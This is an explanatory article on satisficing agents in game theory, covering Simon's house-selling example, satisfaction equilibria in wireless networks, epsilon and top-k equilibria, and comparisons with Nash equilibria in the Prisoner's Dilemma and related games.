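# Satisficing AI agents in games: whether threshold-seeking players reach stable equilibria, and how they compare with expected-utility maximisers

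## Background: payoffs, thresholds and maximisers

Satisficing means accepting any option that meets a set standard, without looking for a better one. The economist Herbert Simon gave the word this sense in the 1950s, in opposition to the dominant view in economics that a rational agent always takes the best option available. Game theorists and engineers have since studied whether satisficing agents settle on stable choices, and on which ones, when each agent's result depends on what the others do. This matters in practice for artificial agents because their designers choose the decision rule. A radio transmitter may need only a minimum data rate, and some AI safety researchers hope that a threshold would restrain runaway optimisation, the pursuit of a goal to extremes that nobody intended.

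### Two ways to sell a house

The rival of the satisficer is the expected-utility maximiser. Suppose that an option P leads to outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and that the agent attaches a number u(x), its utility, to each outcome. The expected utility of P is the probability-weighted average

V(P) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + …

and the maximiser picks the option with the highest V. It need not actually do the sum. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent chooses as though it did, provided its preferences between gambles obey a few conditions. It must rank any two gambles, and do so consistently. It may not hold one outcome infinitely better than another, and its preference between two gambles must survive mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with a third.

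*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) describes a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. In an invented extension of this example, a buyer offers $16,000 today. If the seller refuses, one last buyer will come tomorrow and offer either $25,000 or $10,000, with equal probability, and the seller will have to accept. A maximiser whose utility is measured in dollars values waiting at ½ × 25,000 + ½ × 10,000 = $17,500, so it refuses the $16,000, even though it has a 50% chance of ending up with $10,000. A satisficer sells today because the offer is above $15,000, and it doesn't need to know anything about tomorrow's buyer.

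One objection to rating offers only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory is that $16,000 and $25,000 may both be satisfactory, yet any sensible person prefers $25,000. Simon had two replies. First, offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller never has both to compare. Second, where each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, a two-valued scale can be a fair approximation of the seller's real one. When several acceptable offers come in on the same day, Simon's seller takes the highest. Many later game models go further than Simon did and treat every option that passes the threshold as equally good.

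A maximiser can use a threshold too, so having one does not make an agent a satisficer. In an appendix, Simon worked out the acceptance price that a fully informed maximiser would set each day. It equals the amount the seller can expect to get by waiting, which is $17,500 in the example above. The maximiser derives this threshold from a complete forecast of future offers, while the satisficer takes its threshold from experience, habit or instruction.

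Economists have used this overlap to argue that satisficing is only maximising with search costs included, an approach that George Stigler made influential in 1961. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, accepted the formal equivalence, which he had demonstrated in 1956, and allowed that in the long run a well-adjusted threshold might lead to the same choices as optimal search. But he objected that the seller would have to estimate the marginal cost and return of looking further, in a situation already too complex to calculate. In chess, for example, he estimated that eight moves by each player allow about 10^24 variations. He found that searching for a good move rather than the best one cut the lines worth examining to fewer than 100 in each of two test positions.

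That defence rests on the limits of the chooser. Simon wrote that human beings satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). An engineer may have different reasons to build a threshold into a machine that could compute the optimum. Machine learning practitioners already commonly maximise one measure, such as a classifier's accuracy, and require only that others, such as its running time or its rate of false alarms, stay within set bounds. The threshold then works as a constraint, so once a design meets it, nobody needs to check whether another design would do better on that measure.

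A finite list of options always has a best member, but it may contain no option that passes a satisficer's threshold, or several that do. When several pass, Simon's agent examines the options in sequence and takes the first that passes. For cases where none pass, Simon borrowed from psychology the idea of an aspiration level, a threshold that rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so an agent that keeps failing lowers its threshold until an option passes.

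### Games, best responses and the Prisoner's Dilemma

With more than one agent, the value of an option depends on what the other agents do. A game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every action profile, which is a combination of one action per player. Payoffs here are utilities, so a maximiser tries to make its expected payoff as large as possible.

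A best response is an action that gives a player its highest payoff against what the others are doing. When every player is playing a best response, their actions form a Nash equilibrium, and no player can gain by changing alone. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies, which choose actions at random with set probabilities. Nash assigned to each profile of strategies (one for each player) the set of profiles that "counter" it, those in which each player does as well as possible against the others' original strategies. This assignment has the properties that Kakutani's fixed-point theorem requires (convex sets of counters and a closed graph), so some profile must counter itself, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. Without randomisation, some games have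 no Nash equilibrium.

Epsilon-equilibrium is a common relaxation of Nash equilibrium. It requires that no player can gain more than a fixed amount, epsilon, by changing only its own strategy. When epsilon is zero, the two definitions are the same.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the most common game in this subject. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*, with Row's payoff first in each cell.

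| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, a maximiser playing Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. If Column cooperates with probability q, Row's expected payoff is 3q from cooperating and 5q + (1 − q), or 4q + 1, from defecting. Defecting is therefore better by q + 1, which is at least 1 whatever Row believes about Column. Since the game is symmetric, two maximisers who play it once both defect and get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) points out that this argument does not require the players to know each other's payoffs or to think each other rational.

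The restriction to a single play matters. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, the RAND Corporation mathematicians usually credited with discovering the game, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row to see whether people would learn to reach the equilibrium. The pair did not settle into unconditional defection. Nash commented that this did not refute the argument for a single play, because in a long series a player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves.

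Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, but other profiles become epsilon-equilibria as epsilon increases. When one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator could gain 1 by switching and the defector could gain nothing, so this profile is an epsilon-equilibrium once epsilon reaches 1. Mutual cooperation requires an epsilon of at least 2, because either player could move from 3 to 5 by defecting. Players who tolerate small losses will therefore accept being exploited at a lower epsilon than they need to accept mutual cooperation.

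### Four meanings of "good enough"

Researchers use at least four standards under the name of satisficing or something close to it, and a theorem about one often fails for another. For example, epsilon-equilibrium describes players who do not insist on the best available payoff, but its standard differs from the one Simon's house-seller suggests.

The simplest standard is a fixed payoff. *Quality-Of-Service Provisioning in Decentralized Networks* (Perlaza, Tembine and colleagues, 2011) models radio transmitters that interfere with one another, each of which needs a minimum data rate, Γ. A transmitter that reaches its Γ is satisfied, and neither a higher rate nor its neighbours' success in reaching theirs makes it more so. A strategy profile in which every player meets its own requirement is a satisfaction equilibrium.

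An action can also count as good enough when its payoff lies within epsilon of the best available. For a single agent with a known list of options, this is equivalent to setting a fixed payoff threshold. If the best option yields 10, a threshold of 8 and an epsilon of 2 admit the same choices. In a game the two rules can differ, because the best available payoff depends on the other players. If Row has a threshold of 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both of its actions pass against a cooperator, just as they would with an epsilon of 2. Against a defector Row can get at most 1, so neither action passes. Defection would still be good enough under an epsilon rule, since it is the best Row can do. A player with a fixed threshold can thus be dissatisfied with a best response, and may go on changing its action when a maximiser would not.

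Pradelski and Tarbush (2026), in *Satisficing Equilibrium*, ignore payoff sizes and consider only how actions rank. A player is satisfied with an action if it is among the k best against what the others are doing, so k = 1 requires a best response and k = 2 also allows the second-best. With k = 2 the rule excludes nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player has only two actions. In larger games it can differ sharply from epsilon-equilibrium, which Pradelski and Tarbush illustrate with a game devised by Arad and Rubinstein. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives it, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more. If both ask for 20, either could have had 39 by asking for 19, so each falls 19 shekels short of the best payoff. Yet asking for 20 is the second-best reply to 20. With k = 2 the stable profiles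 are (20, 20), (19, 20) and (20, 19), while for any epsilon below 18 the epsilon-equilibria that exist consist of low requests. Participants in Arad and Rubinstein's experiment tended to ask for high amounts, which fits the ranking standard better, although the match for this game depends on allowing k to be as high as 4.

The remaining standard is Simon's aspiration level, a payoff threshold that the agent revises in response to the payoffs it receives. Whether a payoff of 3 is good enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma then depends on the agent's history: 3 is more than the agent aspires to after a run of mutual defection, but less than it aspires to after a run of exploiting a cooperator. The same profile can therefore satisfy a player at one time but not another, even though the game hasn't changed, so any account of equilibrium must include aspirations as well as actions.

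### Existence, learning and the quality of the outcome

Whichever standard the players use, they may never reach a stable profile even if one exists. For example, two friends want to meet and can each go to one of two cafés. Both going to the same café is a Nash equilibrium, whichever café it is. But if they start at different cafés, and each then goes every day to the café the other chose the day before, they will keep swapping cafés and never meet, even though each is best-responding to the other's last choice.

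Pradelski and Tarbush prove one theorem about when their equilibria exist and another about a process that reaches them. Each theorem covers all but a small fraction of games. Perlaza and colleagues likewise separate the conditions under which all the transmitters can be satisfied from the rule the transmitters use to get there. That rule needs only one bit of feedback.

A learning rule that uses aspirations need not lead to a profile where everyone has merely enough. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) lists several such rules. Some converge to Nash equilibria, another maximises the players' total welfare, and another finds efficient outcomes in coordination games. The guarantees also tend to hold only for certain kinds of game. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*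 (2025) proves convergence to pure Nash equilibria, those without randomisation, for games with positive payoffs in which some sequence of improving moves, one player at a time, leads from any profile to such an equilibrium. The convergence is "in a weak sense", meaning that it concerns where the process spends its time in the long run and does not guarantee that the players stop changing their actions.

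A stable outcome is not necessarily a good one. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two maximisers reach equilibrium by both defecting, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Two satisficers with thresholds of 3 can settle on mutual cooperation, but if both thresholds are lowered to 1, mutual defection satisfies them too. Payoffs also cover only the players, so two pricing programs that both reach their profit targets are in a satisfaction equilibrium even if they do so by overcharging every customer.

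## Satisfaction equilibrium: definition, existence and relation to Nash equilibrium

Ross and Chaib-draa (2006) introduced satisfaction equilibrium, in *Satisfaction Equilibrium*, as the point where a learning process settles. Most equilibrium concepts assume that agents know or can observe one another's actions and rewards. An agent that sees only its own payoffs cannot work out a Nash equilibrium by reasoning, but it can follow the satisfaction principle, which is to keep its current action as long as its payoff is high enough. Play is in equilibrium when every agent is satisfied and so none changes its action. In their experiments, the agents generally coordinated on a Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning that no other outcome would have been better for one agent without being worse for another. That outcome was not always a Nash equilibrium.

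Perlaza, Tembine and colleagues (2010), in a paper also called *Satisfaction Equilibrium*, extended the idea from minimum payoffs to constraints of any kind, and Perlaza and colleagues set out a fuller theory in 2011. A game in their "satisfaction form" has players and actions but needs no payoffs. Instead, each player i has a satisfaction correspondence, fᵢ. This is a rule that takes the actions of all the other players, written a₋ᵢ, and lists the actions that would satisfy player i. The list may contain several actions, one or none. An action profile a is a satisfaction equilibrium if

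aᵢ ∈ fᵢ(a₋ᵢ) for every player i,

so that everyone's action is on its own list. If player i needs a payoff of at least Γᵢ, its list contains every action aᵢ for which uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Γᵢ.

The lists can come from conditions other than a payoff threshold. For example, a warehouse robot might be satisfied whenever no other robot is in its aisle. The lists can also be very restrictive. If fᵢ contains only best responses, the satisfaction equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria, and if it contains the k best actions, they are top-k satisficing equilibria. The definition doesn't specify how easily the players are satisfied, and most of what follows depends on that.

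### The Prisoner's Dilemma by threshold

Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma have the same payoff threshold, t. The payoffs are again 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

| Threshold | Satisfying actions against a cooperator | Satisfying actions against a defector | Satisfaction equilibria |
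|---|---|---|---|
| 0 < t ≤ 1 | cooperate, defect | defect | both cooperate; both defect |
| 1 < t ≤ 3 | cooperate, defect | none | both cooperate |
| 3 < t ≤ 5 | defect | none | none |
| t > 5 | none | none | none |

For thresholds above 1 and up to 3, the only satisfaction equilibrium is mutual cooperation, while the game's only Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, leaves both players dissatisfied. So when Nash equilibria are calculated from the original payoffs, an equilibrium of either kind need not be an equilibrium of the other.

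Mutual cooperation is stable here only because satisfied players don't change their actions. Defecting against a cooperator would satisfy Row just as well as cooperating does. If Row switched to defecting, it would have no reason to switch back, and Column would get 0.

Unequal thresholds can make exploitation an equilibrium. If Row needs a payoff of 5 and Column needs only 0, the one satisfaction equilibrium has Row defecting and Column cooperating. If Row needs 1 and Column needs 3, the only equilibrium is mutual cooperation, because mutual defection would satisfy Row but not Column.

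### When an equilibrium exists

By definition, a satisfaction equilibrium exists exactly when some action profile satisfies every player at once, as Perlaza and colleagues noted in 2010. Players' requirements can be incompatible, so no theorem can guarantee a satisfaction equilibrium in every finite game, as Nash's theorem does for Nash equilibrium. An existence theorem can still be useful if it lets us identify games with compatible requirements without checking every profile.

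The theorems work with a combined correspondence, F. Given a profile a, let each player choose any action that would satisfy it against the others' actions in a. F(a) is the set of all profiles that can result:

F(a) = f₁(a₋₁) × f₂(a₋₂) × … × f_K(a₋K).

A satisfaction equilibrium is a profile that belongs to its own set, a ∈ F(a). When the action sets are convex, for instance when a transmitter can choose any power between zero and its maximum, Kakutani's theorem gives sufficient conditions, much as it does in Nash's proof. A finite list of actions is not convex, so Perlaza and colleagues turned in 2011 to the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which relies on order. They required three things:

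1. The profiles form a complete lattice, an ordered set in which every collection of profiles has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. This holds if each player's actions run from low to high and a profile ranks above another when no player's action in it is lower.
2. F(a) is never empty, so every player always has a satisfying action, whatever the others do.
3. If a ≤ a′, then b ≤ b′ for every b in F(a) and every b′ in F(a′).

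Read literally, the third condition must also hold when a′ is the same profile as a. Any two members b and b′ of F(a) then satisfy both b ≤ b′ and b′ ≤ b, so they are equal. F(a) therefore has only one member, which means that each player has exactly one satisfying action against anything the others do. Thresholds rarely leave only one satisfying action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with t = 1, both actions satisfy a player who faces a cooperator, so the theorem does not apply, even though the game has two satisfaction equilibria.

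A weaker condition is enough: it must be possible to pick one satisfying action for each player in each situation so that the picks never fall when the others' actions rise. For a radio transmitter, the natural pick is the lowest power level that achieves the required data rate, because stronger interference never reduces the power needed. If every transmitter starts at zero and repeatedly moves to its lowest sufficient level, the levels can only rise. Since there are finitely many levels, they eventually stop changing, and the transmitters are then at a satisfaction equilibrium.

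This argument still needs the second condition. In their two-transmitter example, Perlaza and colleagues meet it by assuming that each transmitter can achieve its rate even when the other is at full power. But then both are satisfied when both transmit at full power, so the example hardly needs a fixed-point theorem. The condition fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma for every t above 1, because a player facing a defector has no satisfying action.

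They suggest that many wireless systems can meet it through a "do nothing" action, such as going into standby when the required data rate can't be achieved. But a transmitter on standby isn't delivering that rate, so counting it as satisfied guarantees an equilibrium only by changing the definition of satisfaction.

Randomising also cannot produce a satisfaction equilibrium in a game that has no pure one. Under the 2011 definition, a mixed strategy satisfies a player only if the player meets its constraint with probability 1. Every profile that the players might end up in must therefore satisfy all of them, which makes it a pure satisfaction equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails; one wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ. The game has a Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose heads or tails with equal probability,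 but it has no satisfaction equilibrium, mixed or pure, because no outcome gives both players what they want.

Perlaza and colleagues therefore define a weaker version, the epsilon-satisfaction equilibrium, in which each player is satisfied with probability at least 1 − ε. Here ε is a tolerated chance of failure, rather than a tolerated loss of payoff as in an epsilon-equilibrium. Random play in matching pennies meets the definition with ε = ½.

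An equilibrium with epsilon below 1 exists whenever each player is satisfied in at least one profile, even if those profiles differ between players. In the proof, every player chooses an action uniformly at random. If player j has Nⱼ actions, each profile has probability 1/(N₁ × N₂ × … × N_K), so each player is satisfied with at least that probability. For ten players with ten actions each, this guarantees each player only a one-in-ten-billion chance of being satisfied.

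Such an equilibrium may leave players unsatisfied most of the time, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma with t = 4. Row is satisfied only when it defects and Column cooperates, and Column only when the roles are reversed. If both choose at random with equal probabilities, each is satisfied a quarter of the time, and no pair of independent mixed strategies gives both players more. The smallest possible epsilon is therefore ¾. Either player could double its chance of satisfaction by always defecting, but it has no reason to switch because it already accepts a ¾ chance of being unsatisfied.

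### Satisficers as maximisers of a 0-or-1 utility

A satisficer can also look like a maximiser with a very crude utility function. Give each player a utility of 1 when its action satisfies it and 0 when it doesn't, and let it maximise. Every satisfaction equilibrium is then a Nash equilibrium, because everyone already has the highest utility available. Perlaza and colleagues use a two-by-two game to show that the reverse is false:

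| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Top-Right and Bottom-Left are both Nash equilibria, but only Top-Right satisfies both players, so it is the only satisfaction equilibrium. At Bottom-Left, Row gets 1 and cannot do better, so it has no reason to move. Column gets 0 and would still get 0 after moving to Right, so it can be satisfied only if Row moves to Top.

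The gap can be much wider. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with t above 1 and up to 3, all four profiles are Nash equilibria of the 0-or-1 game, but only mutual cooperation satisfies both players. Whatever a player does, it gets 1 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, so neither player can gain by switching.

Satisfaction equilibria and Nash equilibria differ only when some player has no satisfying action to switch to. If every player always has one, a dissatisfied player could raise its utility from 0 to 1 by switching to it, so no Nash equilibrium contains a dissatisfied player. This is why the two sets of equilibria are the same in the Prisoner's Dilemma when t is above 0 and no higher than 1.

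The 0-or-1 utility accurately describes the preferences of players who care only about meeting a constraint, although Perlaza and colleagues conclude that ordinary games with utilities do not model such players properly. The disagreement is about what should count as stable. Nash equilibrium requires that no player can do better by changing only its own action, while satisfaction equilibrium requires that every player meets its constraint. Neither definition determines whether Column stays at Bottom-Left or keeps trying other actions, which depends on its learning rule.

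### Adding an objective to the constraint

Engineers could already combine minimum requirements with maximising by using the generalised Nash equilibrium, which Gérard Debreu introduced in 1952. In this equilibrium, each player chooses the action with the highest payoff among those that meet its constraint, given what the others are doing. Every generalised Nash equilibrium is a satisfaction equilibrium, since every player meets its constraint. But some satisfaction equilibria are not generalised Nash equilibria, because a player could get a higher payoff from another action that also meets its constraint.

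With t = 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is no longer stable, because defecting against a cooperator also meets the constraint and pays 5. Mutual defection is the only generalised Nash equilibrium. With t = 3, mutual defection pays too little to meet the constraint, so the game has no generalised Nash equilibrium.

Perlaza and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated radio channel. Two transmitters, each with 32 power levels, both needed a data rate of 1.5 bits per second per hertz of bandwidth. When both maximised their rates subject to this requirement, the only equilibrium had transmitter 2 at full power and transmitter 1 silent. More power always raises a transmitter's own rate, so transmitter 2 used full power, and transmitter 1 could not reach the required rate. The same channel had many satisfaction equilibria in which both got the rate they needed. These results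 are for a single set of channel conditions. If both transmitters could reach the required rate while at full power, maximising would not prevent either from doing so.

When a game has many satisfaction equilibria, some will be wasteful. To select among them, Perlaza and colleagues assign each action a level of effort that depends only on the player's own action. In an efficient satisfaction equilibrium, every player uses the action that takes the least effort among those that satisfy it. This is again a generalised Nash equilibrium, but the players minimise effort instead of maximising a rate. They are still indifferent to extra payoff, but because they now optimise over effort, they are no longer pure satisficers.

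In 2010 Perlaza and colleagues stated that, with finitely many actions, an efficient satisfaction equilibrium exists whenever some profile satisfies everyone. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a counterexample. With t = 3, mutual cooperation is the only satisfaction equilibrium. If cooperating takes more effort than defecting, this equilibrium is not efficient, because either player could defect and still be satisfied with less effort.

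They argued that a profile with the least total effort must be stable, because total effort falls whenever a player switches to an easier satisfying action. But the switch may leave another player unsatisfied, and the argument covers only profiles that satisfy everyone. The 2011 paper closes this gap by requiring that exactly the same profiles satisfy every player. This excludes any game in which one player can be satisfied while another is not.

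Even without this condition, an efficient equilibrium can exist. Fasoulakis, Tsiropoulou and Papavassiliou (2018), in *A New Theoretical Evaluation Framework for Satisfaction Equilibria in Wireless Networks*, worked out the case of two transmitters that can choose any power up to a maximum. Let a₂₁ measure how strongly transmitter 2 interferes with receiver 1, and let I₁ be the background noise there. Transmitter 1 reaches its required rate Γ₁ when its power p₁ satisfies

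p₁ ≥ (4^Γ₁ − 1)(a₂₁p₂ + I₁),

and the condition for transmitter 2 is the mirror image. Powers that meet both conditions exist if and only if

a₂₁a₁₂ < 1 / [(4^Γ₁ − 1)(4^Γ₂ − 1)].

The efficient equilibrium is then unique and lies where both conditions hold with equality.

For example, suppose the noise is 1, both interference coefficients are ½ and both required rates are ½. Each transmitter then needs a power of at least half the other's plus 1, so the efficient equilibrium has both at 2. If both required rates double to 1, each needs at least one and a half times the other's power plus 3, and no pair of powers, however large, can meet both demands. The inequality is not quite sufficient because it leaves out the maximum power. In the first case, transmitters with a maximum of 1.5 would have no satisfaction equilibrium even though the inequality holds.

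Fasoulakis and colleagues also measure how much effort players can waste at a satisfaction equilibrium without the least-effort rule. In this example, if the maximum power is 10, the transmitters are still at a satisfaction equilibrium when both use 10, which is five times as much power as they use at the efficient equilibrium. Under the basic definition, neither has a reason to change its power, because both are satisfied.

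### When not everyone can be satisfied

A phone network at rush hour may be unable to give every caller the required data rate, in which case no satisfaction equilibrium exists and the concept cannot identify which outcomes are stable. Goonewardena (2017), in *Distributed Radio Resource Allocation in Wireless Heterogeneous Networks*, therefore developed the generalised satisfaction equilibrium with Perlaza and two other co-authors. In this equilibrium, each player is either satisfied with their current action or has no action that would satisfy them given the others' actions, so fᵢ(a₋ᵢ) is empty for every unsatisfied player.

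Without randomisation, this is the same as a Nash equilibrium of the 0-or-1 game. Bottom-Left in the two-by-two game above now qualifies, because Column is dissatisfied but cannot become satisfied by switching its action. Matching pennies still has no pure equilibrium, because the dissatisfied player can always become satisfied by turning over its coin.

*Bayesian Rationality in Satisfaction Games* (White, Rynkiewicz and colleagues, 2023) gives a more realistic example, a simulation of 100 users choosing among ten base stations. When each user needed 1.5 megabits per second, the users found a profile that satisfied everyone. When each needed 2.2, play settled with 52 users satisfied and the other 48 unable to do better by changing station.

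Goonewardena proves that a generalised satisfaction equilibrium in mixed strategies always exists if each player's constraint is a minimum expected utility. One way to see this is to take any Nash equilibrium of the original game, which Nash's theorem guarantees. Every player there is playing a best response, so a player who falls short of its minimum could not reach it by switching strategy. This is the condition that a generalised satisfaction equilibrium sets for unsatisfied players.

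The guarantee relies on a weaker meaning of satisfaction, in which only a player's expected utility has to reach the minimum. The player can still fall short in half of all rounds, as in matching pennies when the minimum is ½ and winning gives a utility of 1. Similarly, a video call can have an adequate average data rate and still be unsatisfactory because it freezes half the time.

The generalisation also allows outcomes that the original concept excluded. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with t = 3, mutual defection is a generalised satisfaction equilibrium even though it satisfies neither player, as is mutual cooperation, which satisfies both. A designer who cares how many players are satisfied therefore has to count them, because the number can't be inferred from the fact that an outcome is a generalised satisfaction equilibrium.

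### Maximising the probability of satisfaction

In the Bayesian satisfaction games of White and colleagues, each player knows a probability distribution over everyone's actions and tries to maximise its own probability of satisfaction. Such a player is an expected-utility maximiser whose utility is 1 when it is satisfied and 0 otherwise, since the expected value of that utility is the probability of satisfaction. It would change its action to raise that probability from 90% to 95%, whereas a satisficer that accepts a 10% chance of being unsatisfied would not.

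Their equilibrium concept is Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium. A coordinator draws an action profile at random from a distribution that everyone knows, and privately recommends to each player its action in that profile. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can raise its expected utility, here its probability of satisfaction, by disobeying a recommendation. Since every Nash equilibrium of a finite game is also a correlated equilibrium, at least one always exists.

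In the Prisoner's Dilemma with t = 4, the coordinator tosses a fair coin to decide who should defect and who should cooperate. The player told to defect is satisfied. The player told to cooperate knows that the other will defect, so it would be dissatisfied either way and gains nothing by disobeying. Each player is satisfied half the time, which is twice the highest rate both can reach when they randomise independently. White and colleagues' definition of a generalised satisfaction equilibrium for mixed strategies excludes this arrangement, because it requires each player's probability of satisfaction to be 1 or 0.

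Their main theorem states that every generalised satisfaction equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium of the 0-or-1 game. This holds if the definition of the equilibrium requires, as Goonewardena's does, that a dissatisfied player have no way to become satisfied. However, their definition for mixed strategies requires only that a dissatisfied player have zero probability of satisfaction. With t = 4, mutual cooperation meets their definition, because both players get 3 and are certain to be dissatisfied. But it is not a correlated equilibrium, because either player could satisfy itself by defecting.

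White, Nguyen and Nguyen (2024), in *Satisfaction and Regret in Stackelberg Games*, applied the same idea to games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. They proved that a leader that cannot randomise never does worse against a follower that maximises its probability of satisfaction than against one that maximises its payoff. Any payoff-maximising response also maximises the follower's probability of satisfaction, and other responses may do so too. Because the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, these extra responses can only help the leader.

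The tie rule can leave the follower with its worst payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a payoff-maximising follower always defects, so the leader gets at most 1. A follower with a threshold of 1 is content to cooperate with a leader who cooperates, which gives both of them 3. But if the follower's threshold is 3 and the leader defects, neither action satisfies the follower, so it is indifferent and the rule assigns it the action the leader prefers. The follower cooperates and gets 0, while the leader gets 5. A follower that preferred 1 to 0 even when both fall below its threshold would defect instead.

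### How hard the equilibria are to find

Checking whether a profile satisfies everyone is usually easy, but finding one that does may not be. With 20 players and 10 actions each, there are 10^20 profiles to search. Goonewardena relates the search to the constraint satisfaction problem in computer science, where the task is to find values for a set of variables that meet a list of conditions. Here the variables are the players and the values are their actions.

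In map colouring, for example, each country is a player that picks one of three colours and is satisfied if no neighbour has the same one. A satisfaction equilibrium is then a proper colouring of the map. Deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it for every map in polynomial time.

Goonewardena shows that finding a pure generalised satisfaction equilibrium with a given number of satisfied players is NP-hard. The published version, *Generalized Satisfaction Equilibrium for Service-Level Provisioning in Wireless Networks*, states in its abstract that finding any pure equilibrium of this kind is NP-hard, without mentioning the number of satisfied players.

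In map colouring, suppose that countries take turns, and that any country that shares a colour with a neighbour switches to a colour that none of its neighbours has, if there is one. Each switch removes at least one clash and creates none, so the process stops after at most as many switches as there are borders. The result is a generalised satisfaction equilibrium, but not always a satisfaction equilibrium, because some countries may remain dissatisfied even if a proper colouring exists, and a proper colouring is harder to find.

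These results concern games with a compact description, such as a map. If the whole table of 0-or-1 utilities is available, a computer can find every pure equilibrium by going through it once. It can also use linear programming to find a correlated equilibrium that maximises the expected number of satisfied players, since the conditions on the coordinator's distribution are linear inequalities. But the table grows exponentially with the number of players, so neither method is practical for a large network unless the game has structure to exploit.

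## Other definitions of good enough: top-k choices and multiple thresholds

A fixed requirement can be impossible to meet, as when both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma need a payoff of 4. The top-k standard of Pradelski and Tarbush avoids part of this problem, because every player always has a best and a second-best action, whatever the payoffs. The value of k can differ between players.

A player can make a top-k choice without knowing any action's rank. If it has ten actions, examines any eight and takes the best, at most two better actions remain unexamined, so its choice is among the top three. In general, taking the best of any m − k + 1 actions out of m guarantees a top-k choice. This resembles Simon's limited search, except that the player stops after examining a set number of actions rather than when it finds a high enough payoff.

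### Rank and payoff in two similar games

In the 11–20 game, a player earns 20 shekels more by asking for exactly one shekel less than the other player. The best reply to any request above 11 is therefore to ask for one less, and the second-best is to ask for 20. The best reply to 11 is 20. There is no pure Nash equilibrium, because the players cannot both undercut each other, and a player who is undercut always wants to change their request. With k = 2, a player may also ask for 20 and be undercut, so every equilibrium includes at least one request for 20.

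Epsilon-equilibrium gives the opposite prediction because it measures how much a player loses by not choosing its best reply. At (11, 12), the player asking for 12 could have had 20, a loss of 8, while the other player is already choosing its best reply. No profile has a smaller maximum loss, so 8 is the smallest epsilon for which an epsilon-equilibrium exists. At (19, 20), the player asking for 20 could have had 38 by asking for 18, so this profile is an epsilon-equilibrium only if epsilon is at least 18.

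Pradelski and Tarbush compare this with a game of their own, Double or Dozen. Two brothers each write down a number from 1 to 10. If the numbers differ, the one who wrote the smaller number gets that amount plus 12, and the other gets the number he wrote. If they match, each gets double his number. The best replies have the same pattern as in the 11–20 game, and there is again no pure Nash equilibrium. The only equilibrium with k = 2 is (10, 10), where each gets 20 and could have had 21 by writing 9. The second-best reply here gives a player 1 less than the best reply, compared with 19 less at (20, 20) in the 11–20 game.

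A high rank also does not guarantee a particular payoff. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two players each name a whole number of dollars from 2 to 11. If the numbers match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus $2, and the other receives the lower number minus $2. With k = 2, every matching pair is an equilibrium, so the players may get $2 each or $11 each. People in experiments tend to name large numbers, which is consistent with k = 2 but does not follow from it.

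When players have only two actions, k = 2 rules out nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, even a player who cooperates with a defector and gets 0 counts as satisfied. A designer who needs each agent to receive some minimum payoff cannot ensure this by choosing k.

### When a top-k equilibrium exists

Some games have no equilibrium even when k is fairly large. Pradelski and Tarbush show that, for n players with m actions each, some game has no equilibrium at k = m − ⌈m/n⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. When k is one larger, every such game has an equilibrium.

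Counting profiles explains the second half of this result. If two players have ten actions each and k = 6, each player is dissatisfied with its four worst replies to each of the other's actions, which make up 40% of all profiles. Together the players reject at most 80% of profiles, so at least 20% satisfy both. At k = 5 each player rejects half of the profiles, and a game can be arranged so that every profile dissatisfies one of them.

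When there are at least as many players as actions, the guarantee fails for every k below m, because in some games every profile has at least one player choosing its worst reply. Matching pennies is the smallest example, since the loser would always have done better by choosing the other side of the coin.

Such games are rare among games drawn at random. If each player's replies are ranked randomly and independently of everyone else's, a given profile is a pure Nash equilibrium with probability 1/mⁿ. There are mⁿ profiles, so a game has one pure Nash equilibrium on average. With many players, the number of equilibria follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so about 37% of games (1/e) have no pure Nash equilibrium and about 63% have at least one.

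If any one player may take its second-best action while all the others best respond, each of the n players adds an acceptable profile on average, which raises the mean number of such profiles to n + 1. The probability that no profile qualifies falls to about e^−(n+1), and Pradelski and Tarbush prove that the fraction of games without such an equilibrium shrinks exponentially as players are added.

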